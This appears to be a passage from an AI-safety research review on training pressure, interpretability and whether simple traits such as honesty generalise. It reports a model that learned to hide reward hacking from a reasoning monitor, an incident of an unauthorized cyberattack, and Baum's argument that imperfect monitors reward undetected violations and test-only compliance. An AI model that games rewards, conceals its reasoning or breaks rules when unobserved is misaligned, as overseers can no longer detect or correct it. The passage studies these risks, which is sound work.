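Google has reported a clear case of training making a behavior harder to detect, although the measurement was of text and not activations. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, open discussion of such shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

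If those signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model discussed hacks about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

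The result is only an analogy for low-dimensional control, because nobody measured directions in that run. The behavior could have disappeared from the text but stayed in the same place in activation space, where a probe would still have detected it. The closest evidence from activations is Drake and Eberstadt's steering during training, which backfired, probably because the model compensated along the same direction rather than moving the behavior to a new one. Nadaf's ablation of a small subspace did prevent misalignment, so such interventions don't always fail under training.

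### A simple trait and the right conduct

Even a trait that is easy to instill and hard to lose doesn't settle what a model should do in an unfamiliar situation. A model might have a single direction for following safety rules and still have to determine whether a rule applies in a given case. It might also learn to follow the rules only in some contexts.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that current training encourages the latter. Baum starts from an incident in which a model carried out an unauthorized cyberattack despite safety instructions that it appeared to understand. In Baum's analysis, an agent earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose the task is worth 10 points, and breaking a rule raises the chance of success from 40% to 90%, an expected gain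 of 5 points. If the monitor catches 20% of violations and the penalty is 20 points, the expected penalty is only 4 points, so training favors breaking the rule. If the monitor caught 30%, the expected penalty would be 6 points, and training would favor following the rule until the agent learned to avoid detection.

Separate alignment training may not fix this, because a model that can recognize that training can learn to follow the rules there and break them elsewhere. The trait would still appear intact when tested in familiar settings. This is a theoretical argument about incentives, not a measurement of how often models learn to do this.

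There is also evidence that simple traits carry over to new situations better than this suggests. Africa and Irving cite a 2026 study by Jagadeesh and colleagues that mixed a small share of RL data aimed at beneficial traits, such as honesty, into ordinary post-training. The added data improved results on 44 of 53 alignment tests that differed from the training data, and training on health conversations alone reduced deception and reward hacking. Africa and Irving also cite Kutasov and colleagues, who found that training Claude on explanations of why its guidelines exist worked better than training only on examples of compliance. An explanation can help with a case that no example covers, though it also gives the model more to learn than a shift along one direction would.

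In these studies, people could still judge which answers were better. For tasks beyond human judgment, Africa and Irving expect to need scalable oversight, in which models help supervise other models. Some oversight methods might work only if the participating models are already roughly honest, and Africa and Irving think a simple, well-installed trait would be most useful for those methods.
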